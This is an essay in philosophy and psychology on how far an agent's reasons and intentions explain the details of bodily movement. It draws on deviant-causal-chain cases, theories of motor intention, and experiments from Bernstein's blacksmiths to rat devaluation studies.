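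Davidson despaired of giving a general account of how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to count as an intentional action. Keil defends this "defeatism" in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, and Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* (2009) that nobody needs a general criterion. Others have proposed one.

### Matching the details of the intention

Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979 that an intentional movement must be sensitive to the intention behind it. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* explains this to mean that the movement responds specifically to the content of the mental state that causes it. If the intention had differed in its details, the movement would have differed to match.

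This gives the right result for the climber. If he had thought of letting the rope slide slowly through his fingers, he would have been just as unnerved and lost his grip in the same way. The calm climber, however, would have let go slowly if he had meant to.

If Peacocke is right, intentions explain some features of the route. When the speed of a movement depends on the speed the agent intended, the intention explains why the movement was slow rather than fast. But an intention is not the same as a reason, since Clyde can choose the hall for no particular reason. A reason explains a feature of the route by way of an intention only if it explains why the agent intended that feature.

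It is hard to say how sensitive a movement must be to the intention. Suppose that thinking about using his left hand weakens the climber's left hand, and thinking about using his right weakens his right. Then the hand that slackens depends on which one he thought of using, but he still doesn't drop the man intentionally. Peacocke could require the movement to match the intention over a wider range of details, such as speed and timing, but it isn't obvious how wide the range must be.

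The condition that a movement match the agent's intention should apply only to details that the intention contains. In Tännsjö's example, which Di Nucci discusses, a man wants to kick a ball, and his legs make many movements that are not responses to the content of that wish. Di Nucci observes that a causal theorist can accept this by saying that the man kicks the ball intentionally but does not intentionally lift his leg by 12 centimetres. With this limit, the condition supports the weak thesis, provided that the agent had reasons for the intended details.

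Peacocke described a case that his condition doesn't settle. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates the nerves that lead to her muscles, so that her body moves just as she intended. The movement is perfectly sensitive to her intention, but Peacocke denies that it is her action, because she did not originate it. He therefore ruled out causal chains that run through another person's intentions. John Bishop's example suggests that this is too strict. In it, an assistant merely holds together some wires that connect the patient's nerves. The causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional action too, yet the patient still seems to move her own arm.

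Bishop distinguished the two cases by feedback. A person moving her arm normally receives information about how the movement is going and uses it to regulate the movement. The patient still gets this information when the assistant helps, but in the other case the neurophysiologist gets it instead. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to her. Mirrors and fake images could also give an agent feedback unrelated to her own arm, which might still happen to move as she intended. These cases show that sensitivity to feedback may not be sufficient for intentional action, but they leave open whether it is necessary, which is the question that matters for routes.

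Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed instead that the agent must follow a plan contained in his intention. The man who woke the pigs had planned to kill his enemy with a bullet, so he did not follow his plan. Di Nucci answers that one can construct a new deviant case for any plan. Suppose the bullet hits the victim's chest, as planned, but a bulletproof vest stops it and she falls onto a knife. Or suppose an invisible superhero grabs the bullet halfway and guides it exactly where the gunman meant it to go. Everything then happens according to plan, but Di Nucci denies that the gunman killed her intentionally.

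He thinks control is missing, and he bases his account on Harry Frankfurt's notion of guidance. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill and never intervenes, because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car is still under his guidance, since he is ready and able to intervene. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, also treats control as central. On his account, an agent has control over his behaviour if it would repeatedly and flexibly match his plans in a suitable range of circumstances.

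An agent's goal can explain part of how he acts even when his plan contains little detail, because he controls his movements to achieve the goal. When a driver has to steer to stay on the road, his goal explains why he turns the wheel. It doesn't explain the exact line the car takes, because many other lines would also keep it on the road. This supports a modest form of the weak thesis, on which a goal explains why an agent makes some corrections but not why he follows one acceptable route rather than another.

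### Plans that leave the means open

Sensitivity applies only to the details that an intention contains, so it matters how many details intentions usually contain. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that they often contain very few. He regards an intention as a commitment to a plan, and plans are normally partial, settling an end and leaving the means for later.

Someone who decides in January to attend a conference in June no longer has to consider whether to go, but has to work out how. In the meantime, she and other people can make arrangements that depend on her going. Bratman thinks that her plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and that she must work out the means in time to carry them out.

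In January the strong thesis seems right about her, because her reasons for going explain why she will be at the conference but not how she will get there. If she later books a train because she hates flying, she has a reason for part of the route. So someone's reasons can explain more of a journey as she plans it.

People usually don't plan their actions down to the level of muscle movements. Blomberg and Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions and Non-Observational Knowledge of Action*, quote Bratman's remark that his intentions are typically "at a level of abstraction appropriate to my skills". A basketball player may intend to shoot a jump shot without intending to stop on his left foot, though stopping on that foot is part of the shot. A beginner whose coach has just corrected his footwork may well intend to stop on his left foot. The beginner's reasons then explain which foot he stops on, while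 the experienced player's reasons may not.

People can also settle details in advance. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer uses the term "implementation intention" for an if-then plan that says when, where and how to act, such as "When I finish breakfast, I will phone the dentist." Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, cite ample evidence that such plans make people more likely to achieve their goals. Gollwitzer explains this by proposing that the cue sets off the behaviour automatically. In Dretske's terms, the end of breakfast is the triggering cause, and making the plan is a structuring cause. The person's reason for choosing that moment helps explain the timing of the call, even if she doesn't think about that reason when she phones.

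### Three levels of intention

Several philosophers distinguish the intention someone forms in advance from the one that guides her as she acts. Elisabeth Pacherie added a third level to connect intentions with neuroscientists' findings about movement. In her model, all three levels can operate at once during the action.

| Level | What it specifies | In reaching for a cup | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
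| Distal intention | A goal, often with a partial plan | To have some coffee after finishing this page | Whether the action still makes sense given the agent's reasons |
| Proximal intention | An action that fits the situation as the agent now perceives it | To pick up that cup now | Progress towards the immediate goal |
| Motor intention | The movements, in a form that the motor system can execute | The type of grip, the force, and the direction and angle of the reach | Fine details, through fast automatic corrections |

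Motor intentions involve motor representations. These are states of the motor system that represent an action or its outcome and can guide movements towards it. People also form motor representations when they watch someone else act or imagine acting. Pacherie uses "motor intention" only for the motor representations that bring about the action they represent.

In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo describes two kinds of evidence that the brain represents actions before they happen. In 1917 Karl Lashley reported on a patient who had no sensation in one leg but could still bend that knee to an angle the experimenter had indicated, even when blindfolded. He could not have been relying on sight or feeling. Musicians can alternate their fingers at up to 16 strokes a second, too fast for feedback from one stroke to influence the next.

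Motor representations vary in how detailed they are. In recordings from the premotor cortex of monkeys, some neurons fired only when the animal grasped something with a particular grip. Others fired when it grasped something with its hand, whatever the grip, and others when it used either its hand or its mouth. So the motor system represents something very like an outcome, getting hold of an object, as well as particular ways of doing so. This makes it hard to defend the strong thesis by saying that intentions deal with outcomes and the motor system deals only with how to achieve them.

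The model also suggests what goes wrong in deviant chains. Mylopoulos and Pacherie give the example of John, who intends to kneel and propose marriage, but is so overcome with emotion that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention causes the movement without the motor intentions that normally produce kneeling. Magill gives a similar diagnosis in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*. The climber lost his grip because he was aware of what he was contemplating, so Magill argues that the proper cause of an action must be a mechanism the agent is not directly aware of. Nervousness could still conceivably trigger the motor intention itself, which is perhaps why Mylopoulos and Pacherie claim to explain many of these cases but not all.

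The philosopher Daniel Burnston distinguishes two views of how far an intention at one level fixes what happens at the next. On the determination view, an intention to pick up a cup, together with background conditions, is sufficient for one particular motor representation. On the biasing view, the intention only makes a range of motor representations available. Burnston favours biasing, because the intention doesn't specify how hard to grip or from what angle to approach, which depend on the cup's size, shape, location and material. Mylopoulos and Pacherie agree.

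Biasing fits the weak thesis well. People grasp a cup differently depending on whether they want to drink from it or turn it over, so their goal explains something about the grip. Their beliefs may explain more, as when someone takes a cup by the handle because she thinks the cup is hot. But vision can give the motor system information about the cup's exact width even if she has no belief about it. In that case, her goal and beliefs together don't explain how far her fingers open.

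The lower levels can also keep working without a higher-level plan. Magill imagines someone who goes to the stairs to exercise a cramped leg by stepping on and off the bottom step. Lost in thought, he climbs halfway up. He had no reason to climb the stairs and had not planned to, yet his steps were well coordinated. Magill counts the climb as intentional. Habit explains the climb better than any reason he had.

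### The interface problem

If intentions and motor representations both represent outcomes, perhaps motor representations simply are intentions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia, in *Intention and Motor Representation in Action Explanation*, argue that they are not, because the two differ in format. A map and a set of written directions can represent the same route in different formats, and it takes work to get from one to the other. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

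1. Only representations with a common format can combine in inference.
2. Any two intentions can combine in practical reasoning.
3. At least one intention, such as the intention to visit Lyon on Friday, is a propositional attitude, a state whose content a sentence can express.
4. So all intentions are propositional attitudes.
5. No motor representations are propositional attitudes.
6. So no motor representations are intentions.

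This creates what they call the interface problem. When someone picks up a cup, her intention and her motor representations must specify outcomes that match. Two outcomes match if, in the circumstances, one would normally at least partly cause or constitute the other. For example, closing the fingers round the cup matches having the cup in one's hand. The problem is to explain how states in different formats match other than by accident. If they matched only by luck, picking up a cup would be rather like the climber losing his grip.

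Different movements can match the same intention. Reaching with the left hand and reaching with the right would both match the intention to have the cup. An intention might therefore determine the outcome and leave the rest to the motor system, so the problem itself doesn't favour either thesis. The proposed solutions differ on how much of the movement an intention can determine.

In their own solution, Butterfill and Sinigaglia compare intending an action to pointing at a line on a map and saying, "Follow that route." The speaker need not describe the route, because the map shows it. Similarly, an intention could have the content "Do that", where "that" refers to an action by way of a motor representation of its outcome. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the speaker has to point at the right line, and that the proposal doesn't explain how an intention picks out the right motor representation.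 Even if the proposal could explain this, an agent who refers to a whole action need not have a reason for each part of it. For example, a walker who follows a line on the map because it leads to the pub has no reason for most of its bends.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie rely on learning instead. A figure-skating fan may know what a triple salchow is without being able to do one. A skater who can do it has what they call an executable action concept, which practice has linked to a motor schema. A schema stores the general form of an action, such as the order and relative speed of its parts, and leaves certain values open. For a reach, these include the distance from hand to target and the angle of the elbow. When the concept is part of a proximal intention, it activates the schema, and perception helps fill in the values. Critics object that the account leaves too many details unspecified. If the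 account is right, it supports the weak thesis, because someone's reason for choosing a type of action can explain the general form of her movement but not the exact angle of her elbow.

Brozzo accepts the "Do that" solution but objects to calling every motor representation that guides an action an intention. An intention, in her view, must be open to awareness, able to combine with other attitudes in reasoning, and subject to a demand for consistency with the agent's beliefs and other intentions. Some of Pacherie's motor intentions fail these tests. Brozzo reserves the term "motor intention" for states that pass them and are as detailed as some motor representations. For example, a pianist playing a trill may intend to alternate two keys with her thumb and middle finger because the score prescribes that fingering.

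Mylopoulos and Pacherie think this is largely a question of terminology. On their account, motor intentions rarely conflict with the agent's other attitudes for long, because proximal intentions constrain them and higher levels help correct errors. They add that motor intentions as Brozzo describes them are hard to tell apart from proximal intentions.

How detailed an agent's intentions are matters more for explaining how it acts than for explaining what it brings about. Markos Valaris, whose argument Blomberg and Brozzo discuss, gives the example of Raji, who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water. He claims that she knows, without observing herself, that she is putting one foot in front of the other, and that each of these movements is intentional. If intentions specified only which skills to use, and not the movements involved, an expert would seem to know less about what she was doing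 than a beginner. Blomberg and Brozzo reply that an expert cook can have several intentions at once, from making an omelette to making a particular downward stroke with the knife, without deliberating about each.

However, they do not think that intentions extend to every detail. In an experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod, people tracing a line towards a target knew they were reaching for the target but not exactly what path their hand took. On this view, a reason can explain a feature of the route only if the agent could be aware of intending it.

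Joshua Shepherd proposed in 2017 that some intentions have two formats, one for reasoning and one for controlling movement. His evidence comes from experiments in which people reach for a target without seeing their arm, while a cursor on a screen shows where their hand is. The experimenters then rotate the cursor's path, so that a straight reach sends the cursor to one side. In a 2006 study, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer told participants to compensate by aiming 45 degrees away from the target. The cursor reached the target immediately, but as the participants continued, their hands drifted and the cursor missed by more and more.

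Shepherd noted that the drift was relative to where people were aiming, and inferred that their intention was partly in motor format. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answered that two closely linked states would produce the same result.

Since 2020, Ellen Fridland has used these experiments to argue that the link between intentions and the motor system lies in "practical intentions", which specify the means to an end. A later study found that the automatic learning centred on the place where participants said they were aiming, rather than on the final target or where the hand actually went. Fridland also rejects the fourth step of Butterfill and Sinigaglia's argument. Someone can plan an action by picturing it and commit herself to what she has pictured, so not every intention needs to be propositional.

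The experiments give the weak thesis some direct support. The participants aimed to one side because they believed this would bring the cursor to the target, so their reason explains the direction of their aim. It doesn't explain the drift, which took the cursor away from the target.

### Whether skilled movement is automatic

Some philosophers think that the fine detail of skilled movement is automatic. David Papineau argued in 2013 that a batsman's stroke is more like a reflex than a consciously controlled sequence, because there is too little time between the bowler's delivery and the shot for deliberation. The batsman's conscious decision comes earlier. He may decide to bat aggressively, which prepares a set of trained responses, and the arrival of the ball then triggers one of them.

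In 2013, Jason Stanley and John Krakauer divided skill into knowledge of facts and "motor acuity". Someone who can ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. Motor acuity is the precision of her movements. It improves with practice, much as perception can, but they do not count it as knowledge.

Fridland (2014) complained in *They've lost control* that Stanley had reduced control to a passive, automatic process. *Skill and motor control* develops this into an argument that skilled movement is intelligent "all the way down". A reflex normally runs to its end once it starts. But experienced typists can stop in the middle of a word when they hear a signal, and faster typists take no longer to stop than slower ones. Skilled movements also vary each time, and practice reduces the variation mainly in the features that matter to the task. This suggests that the agent's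 goal both starts the movement and affects it while it is under way.

Papineau could reply that an automatic process can do this too. The batsman's decision might set in advance which errors his motor system will correct, just as setting a thermostat makes it correct the temperature and not the humidity. Fridland would answer that goals can change mid-action, and that the corrections then change with them. But someone can also turn a thermostat's dial while the heater is running. So sensitivity to a goal is probably not enough to make a process intelligent. The question about routes, however, requires only that the details of the movement depend on the goal.

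Fridland also holds that practical intentions do not specify these details, because corrections happen too fast for intentions to make them and because people with the same intention can differ in skill. All the runners in a race intend to start when the gun goes off, but some start better than others. This is compatible with her view that fine control is intelligent, because a movement can depend on a goal in ways that no intention specifies. A gymnast on a beam may intend to do a cartwheel slowly and pause at the top without intending any of the small adjustments that keep her on the beam. She still makes them because she is trying to stay on it.

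None of these views supports the strong thesis. Even on Papineau's view, a batsman's reason for batting aggressively explains something about how he bats, though not the exact path of the bat. On Stanley and Krakauer's account, a cyclist's knowledge of a way to ride helps explain why she rides that way, while motor acuity accounts for the finer details. On Fridland's view, reasons can explain more of the path of a movement, because a goal can explain corrections that the agent never thought about. They still don't explain all of it, since variation that makes no difference to the task tends to go uncorrected.

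### Selecting one response among many

Someone at a breakfast table can see a cup, a newspaper and a knife, and she could grasp, push or point at any of them. Before she can act, something has to connect one of the things she sees with one of the things she could do. Wayne Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem.

As Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe Wu's account, an intention solves the problem by directing attention. If she intends to drink, her attention selects the cup, and information about the cup then helps set her reach and grip. Her goal explains why her hand goes to the cup rather than the newspaper, and why she grasps the cup rather than pushing it away. The cup's size and position explain how wide she opens her fingers. Wu's account is a form of the weak thesis, and it describes how a goal could explain some features of a movement and not others.

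Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts absorbed in what they are doing don't need to represent a goal, because the situation prompts the right response. Fridland replies with the example of a gymnast on a beam, who has practised turns, leaps, handsprings and dismounts there. The beam and her training together don't determine which she will do next. By contrast, some patients with frontal brain damage feel compelled to use whatever is in front of them, such as a hairbrush or a glass of water. Fridland thinks it would be strange to treat this as a model of expertise.

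Intentions can also prepare an agent to notice things they don't expect. If a wasp lands on the rim as the woman at the breakfast table reaches for her cup, she may notice it at once and draw back her hand. She hadn't planned for a wasp, but her wish to drink without being stung helps explain why her hand changed direction.

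## Experiments on goals and movements

If a goal explains only some features of a movement, those features should stay the same when someone repeats the action with the same goal, while the others vary. Experimenters can check this by recording many repetitions. They can also change the goal and see which features change with it, or remove the goal and see whether the movement stops.

### One goal, many movements

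In 1930 the Soviet neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein published recordings of professional blacksmiths cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. According to *Correcting Ryle's Mistake* (Huffermann, 2024), the smiths' joint angles varied a good deal from one blow to the next, but the hammer's path hardly varied. The joints can't have varied independently, because their deviations would then have thrown the hammer off its path. When the elbow bent further than normal, the shoulder or wrist must usually have compensated.

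An arm has more joints and muscles than it needs to hit a chisel, so the nervous system can combine them in almost endless ways to deliver the same blow. Researchers call this motor redundancy. Bernstein called the result "repetition without repetition" because the smiths solved the same task repeatedly, but never with quite the same movements. He found no sign that practice had led them to a single best pattern.

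A smith's goal of cutting the metal explains why the hammer lands on the chisel, but not why his elbow was at different angles on the third and fourth blows. It is less clear whether the goal explains the hammer's path. Other paths would also have ended at the chisel, though perhaps with a weaker or less accurate blow. A feature of the movement may stay the same from blow to blow because the goal requires it, or because of habit or the build of the arm.

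In 1930, the psychologist D. A. Macfarlane published an experiment on rats in a flooded maze. He taught some rats to swim through it and others to wade, then made the swimmers wade and the waders swim. The rats still found their way with little disruption. Psychologists were then debating what a rat learns when it learns a maze, and the result counted against the view that it learns a chain of movements, each triggered by the feel of the previous one in the muscles and joints. A chain of swimming movements could hardly have guided a rat that was now wading.

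Karl Lashley and a colleague got a similar result in 1926. They trained rats in a maze with eight blind alleys until each rat made ten runs in a row without a mistake, then damaged the rats' cerebellums, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Afterwards, some of the rats could only roll through the maze, but they remembered the way.

These rats moved their limbs in new ways but made the same turns as before. The turns are also part of the route, and a rat's full reason can explain them if the rat wants the food at the end and has learned where the alleys lead. So the results fit the strong thesis only if "route" means the limb movements and not the path through the maze.

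Edward Tolman's laboratory later tested what explains a rat's turn in a maze. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a cross-shaped maze in which a rat started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. In one task the food was always in the same place, so the rat had to turn one way from the north and the other way from the south. In the other task the experimenters moved the food so that a right turn always led to it. A rat that has learned the first task turns according to where the food is. In the second task, getting food depends on the turn itself, much as it depended on the paw for the rat that got food only when it pressed with its left.

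However, long practice can tie a rat to particular movements. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes a 1908 experiment in which Harvey Carr and John Watson shortened an alley in a maze that their rats knew well, and the rats ran into the end wall.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

Bernstein's smiths kept the hammer steady even though their joints were not, and it was unclear how the nervous system could do this. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan addressed this problem in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). They said earlier theories had emphasised either people's success in achieving their goals or the variability of their movements, without reconciling the two.

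Feedback control is optimal if it minimizes a chosen quantity, usually a combination of task errors and the effort of moving. Todorov and Jordan showed that when movements are subject to random error, the best strategy is to correct a deviation only if it interferes with the task. They named this strategy the minimal intervention principle in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002).

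Suppose a woman has to press on a sensor with two fingers, using a total force of 10 newtons. At one moment she presses with 6 newtons with one finger and 5 with the other, so the total is 1 newton too high. The two forces also differ by 1 newton, but nobody has asked her to press equally.

Let *a* and *b* be the changes she makes to the two forces. To restore the total, she needs *a* + *b* = −1. Suppose the effort of a correction is *a*² + *b*², so that one large change takes more effort than two small ones. Substituting *b* = −1 − *a* gives an effort of 2*a*² + 2*a* + 1, which is lowest when *a* = −½ and therefore *b* = −½.

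| Correction | Forces afterwards (newtons) | Total | Difference | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 5 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Half a newton off each finger | 5.5 and 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One newton off the first finger | 5 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Taking half a newton off each finger restores the total and leaves the difference between the fingers unchanged. Making the forces equal as well would mean taking a full newton off one finger, which would require twice the effort. It would also make the total less accurate, because muscles carry out large commands less precisely than small ones. If the random error in each change is typically 10% of its size, the two small changes leave an error of about 0.07 newtons in the total, and the single large change leaves an error of 0.1 newtons.

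On the next press her fingers will deviate differently, and she will again correct the total but not the difference. Over a hundred presses, the total stays close to 10 newtons while the difference varies.

Her goal explains why the total stays close to 10 newtons, and it helps explain why the difference between her fingers varies so much more than the total across the whole series of presses. If she were also trying to press equally with both fingers, the difference would count as an error and she would correct it. Her goal doesn't explain why the difference on this particular press is 1 newton rather than 0.3.

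People's corrections seem to depend on the task in this way. The theory predicts that people correct sideways errors less strongly when reaching for a wide target than for a narrow one. *Contextual cues are not unique for motor learning* (2022) reports that earlier experiments agreed with such predictions. In its own experiments, participants reached for targets of the same shape under different task requirements and corrected their errors differently.

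Other results count against the principle, at least as a complete account. In *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task* (2024), participants moved a stick with both hands. The experimenters made the stick appear to tilt by up to 6 degrees either way, which didn't affect whether its tip reached the target. Participants still corrected the tilt, and those whom it should have surprised most corrected it most. The study proposes that the motor system predicts what the person will see and adjusts movement to reduce any mismatch. If so, some corrections serve no goal of the agent's, and we can't infer that a feature matters to her just because her body corrects it.

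The pattern of variability can also arise without feedback. When people are asked to point to any spot on a line, their errors are larger along the line, where they don't matter, than across it, where they do. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* (2020) showed in a model that a person could produce this pattern by tightening opposing muscles in advance, which stiffens the arm against the errors that matter. The goal would still explain the pattern, but through how the person prepared the movement rather than through corrections during it.

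The nervous system corrects movements through several feedback loops. *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* (2023) found that only some of these loops responded to the reward a person expected, whereas models of optimal feedback control had generally assumed that any of them could. A goal may therefore explain a slow correction but not a faster one in the same reach.

People also move more alike than their goals require. A hand could take endless paths to a cup of coffee, but *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, notes that different people reach in much the same way. Modellers explain this by assuming that movements are optimised for more than reaching the cup. Some models select the smoothest hand path, while others minimise muscle effort or sudden changes in the turning forces at the joints. Todorov, in *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control*,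 judged that models of this general type had explained more findings than any other.

The success of these models doesn't show that goals explain the path of the hand, because the models predict the path from the goal together with other quantities to be minimized. Some of those quantities could be part of an agent's reasons. For example, a tired man may reach slowly to spare his arm. But hardly anyone has a desire about the turning forces at his elbow, so a model can accurately predict a feature of the path without giving the agent's reason for it.

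### Grasping with the next step in mind

Bernstein and Macfarlane studied how movements varied when the goal stayed the same, whereas the psychologist David Rosenbaum changed the goal. He got the idea from a waiter who picked up upturned glasses with his thumb pointing down, so that he could turn each glass over and hold it comfortably while he filled it.

In 1990 Rosenbaum and his colleagues asked people to pick up a horizontal bar with the right hand and stand one end of it on a disc. To stand the right end on the disc, people took the bar with the palm facing down. To stand the left end on it, they took the bar with the palm facing up, which is more awkward at the start. In both cases they finished with the thumb pointing up, whereas the opposite grip would have left the thumb pointing down and the arm twisted. Rosenbaum called this the end-state comfort effect.

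The grip is part of how the participants moved the bar to the disc, since either grip could get it there. The grip changed with the goal, even though the bar and its starting position stayed the same. The participants took the bar palm up because they meant to stand its left end on the disc, and they would have taken it palm down to stand its right end there.

A defender of the strong thesis can point out that the goal of standing the left end on the disc favours neither grip by itself. Only a preference for comfort makes the palm-up grip better. She could then call finishing comfortably a second goal, and the comfortable posture a second outcome. But the participants reached that posture with both grips, using one for each end of the bar. The second goal doesn't explain why they used the palm-up grip for the left end unless we add that they were trying to put that end down. The two goals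 together explain how they picked up the bar, as the weak thesis claims.

In 2007 Daniel Weiss, Jason Wark and Rosenbaum found the same effect in cotton-top tamarins, a species of small monkey. The tamarins grasped an upturned cup with the thumb down to get at the food inside. Studies of preschool children have given mixed results, so people may take years to become reliable at planning a grip this way. In experiments that Oliver Herbort and Martin Butz published in 2011, people's grips on a cup depended partly on what they were about to do with it and partly on how they habitually grasped cups.

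### Reaching to drink and reaching to pour

Rosenbaum's two grips are easy to tell apart by eye. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, looked for much smaller differences. They filmed 17 people reaching for a glass bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. They tracked 20 reflective markers on the hand and used them to calculate 16 measures, such as the height and speed of the wrist and the gap between thumb and index finger, at ten points during each reach. They ignored everything after the person lifted the bottle.

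A statistical classifier then sorted the reaches into those for pouring and those for drinking. In a test that held back one case at a time, it classified 92.3% of the reaches correctly, while guessing would have got 50% right. So the people's intentions affected how they reached before they did anything specific to drinking or pouring.

Human observers did much worse. Cavallo and colleagues showed people videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and asked whether the person was going to drink or pour. The observers also rated their confidence, which let the researchers calculate the area under the curve, a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Observers scored 0.608 on the 100 most typical reaches. Another group, shown 256 reaches that included less typical ones, scored 0.531, which was not reliably better than guessing.

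For a last group, the researchers chose the reaches using a model of how earlier observers had decided. Those observers had tended to answer "drink" when the wrist was high late in the reach and "pour" when it was low. On the 100 new reaches the model predicted would be easiest, people were right 67.7% of the time. The 20 observers in a follow-up, *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), were right about three-quarters of the time.

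Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, tested whether people can also tell intentions from movements in everyday scenes, and expected that they could. Their 64 videos showed the whole upper body of a person across a table, who took a cup either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. The videos used four different cups and four actors, who wore hats that hid their eyes.

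| Study | Observers | What they watched | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues | 18 | The 100 most typical reaches | Score of 0.608 | 0.5 |
| Cavallo and colleagues | 17 | 256 reaches, typical and untypical | Score of 0.531 | 0.5 |
| Cavallo and colleagues | 17 | 100 reaches chosen as easy to read | 67.7% correct | 50% |
| *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* | 20 | Reaches to drink and to pour | 74% correct for drinking, 73% for pouring | 50% |
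| Rutkowska and colleagues, in the laboratory | 30 | 64 everyday scenes | Median of 50.8% correct | 50% |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, online | 49 | The same 64 scenes | Average of 46.9% correct | 50% |

The laboratory group in this last study did very slightly better than chance. The researchers then preregistered and ran the larger experiment online, and found strong evidence that people did no better than chance. They had not measured the actors' movements, however, so they could not tell whether the observers had missed the relevant differences or the movements had hardly differed. *Doing It Your Way*, a 2016 study, found that some people's styles of reaching made their intentions harder to judge.

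The observers' poor results show how well people read movements, whereas the two theses are about what explains the movements. A goal can affect the height of someone's wrist even if nobody watching could tell. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* (2023) measures the information in a reach separately from how observers use it. For the two theses, the classifier's 92.3% matters more than the observers' 51.9% on the larger set of reaches.

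But the classifier had only two answers to choose from, so its success at telling drinking from pouring doesn't show that it could distinguish either from the many other things one can do with a bottle. How well intentions can be identified from movements also depends on the setting. *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* (2026) describes a competitive game with three possible actions, in which a classifier identified an opponent's intended action 47.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. The effect is real, but the intended action leaves most of the variation in the players' movements unexplained.

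It is also unclear which goal the wrist height reflects. A person has to bring the bottle to her mouth to drink from it, and tilt it over something to pour. The reach may prepare for that next movement, whatever its purpose. Two people who pour, one to water a plant and the other to wash a wound, might reach in exactly the same way. So the experiment supports the claim that the immediate goal explains something about the reach, but leaves open whether a more distant goal does.

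### Pressing for food or from habit

All these experiments depend on the assumption that the people and animals had the goals in question. That is reasonable for a volunteer who has agreed to put a bar on a disc, but less so for a trained rat. The rat that Dretske used to explain how a state gets its meaning may press the lever because it wants food, or simply because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing, and its movements would look the same in either case.

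The American psychologist Edward Thorndike favoured the second kind of explanation. From 1898 he reported experiments in which he shut cats in boxes that they could open by pressing a lever or pulling a string. A cat clawed and bit at everything until it happened to open the box, and over many trials it escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that a good result strengthens the link between a situation and a response, but that the animal doesn't learn that the response brings the result. Blaisdell remarks that a child who learned only in this way wouldn't know why she was lifting the lid of the cookie jar.

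Tolman thought that animals expect particular results and act to get them. He and Charles Honzik tested rats in a maze of linked T-shaped junctions. One group found no food at the end for ten days and kept entering many dead ends. They found food on the eleventh day, and on the next run their errors dropped to about the level of rats that had found food from the beginning. The rats had evidently learned the maze without food and used that knowledge once they had a reason to. But Blaisdell notes that in experiments like this one, the new result might have strengthened new links between situation and response, as Thorndike's theory allows.

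Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson avoided this problem in 1981 by changing how much the rats wanted the food while leaving the food itself alone. The method, called outcome devaluation, has three steps:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat the food and makes it ill with a mild toxin, until it avoids that food.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, and the experimenter records how much it presses while no food arrives.

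If pressing is only a response to the lever, the second step should not weaken it, because the rat fell ill away from the lever. If the rat presses to get the food, it should now press less. No food is given in the third step because a rat that pressed and then tasted the disgusting food could learn on the spot to stop. Adams and Dickinson's rats were reluctant to press as soon as they returned, so they had been pressing for the food at the end of training.

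In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla ruled out the possibility that the illness had made the rats sluggish in general. Their rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, for instance sugar solution for the lever and pellets for the chain. After the experimenters paired one food with the toxin, the rats made the response that had earned it less often but kept making the other. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result without a toxin. They let rats eat their fill of one of two flavoured foods for an hour, and the rats then pressed less on the lever that had produced that food.

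Early attempts at devaluation sometimes failed. Blaisdell attributes this to the rats not having tasted the food again after the illness. In most cases a rat has to do so before it presses less, apparently because it needs to find out that it no longer likes the food. So a rat that keeps pressing may still be pursuing the food, not knowing how bad it would now taste. In the same way, a person who doesn't yet know he has gone off a dish still orders it because he wants it.

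A second test examines whether the rat grasps that pressing produces food. If food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses, a rat that was pressing to get food no longer needs to press. Several psychologists call behaviour goal-directed only if it depends on both the value of the result and the link between the action and the result. These conditions correspond closely to the desire and the belief in a full reason.

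### What overtraining changes

Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before. The usual interpretation is that the longer training had turned pressing into a habit. The missing taste test can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since it would have affected both.

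"It pressed because it wanted the food" was therefore true of the rats with 100 presses and apparently false of those with 500, at least at the time of the test. Food still explains how the overtrained rats came to press, because their history with it is what Dretske calls a structuring cause of the link between the lever and the pressing. But the less trained rats had the same kind of history, so a past in which food rewarded pressing is not enough to show that an animal presses now because it wants food. Dretske also requires a present desire, and the devaluation test shows whether that desire still affects the pressing.

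Navigation can change in a similar way. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh reported that rats in a maze with a choice of arms first went to the place where the food had been, but later in training made the turn they had always made. When the researchers temporarily inactivated the brain region behind the turning habit, the rats went to the place again, so practice had overridden their knowledge of where the food was without erasing it. Rats that had to escape from water in a later experiment showed the opposite order, starting with a fixed turn and then switching to a place.

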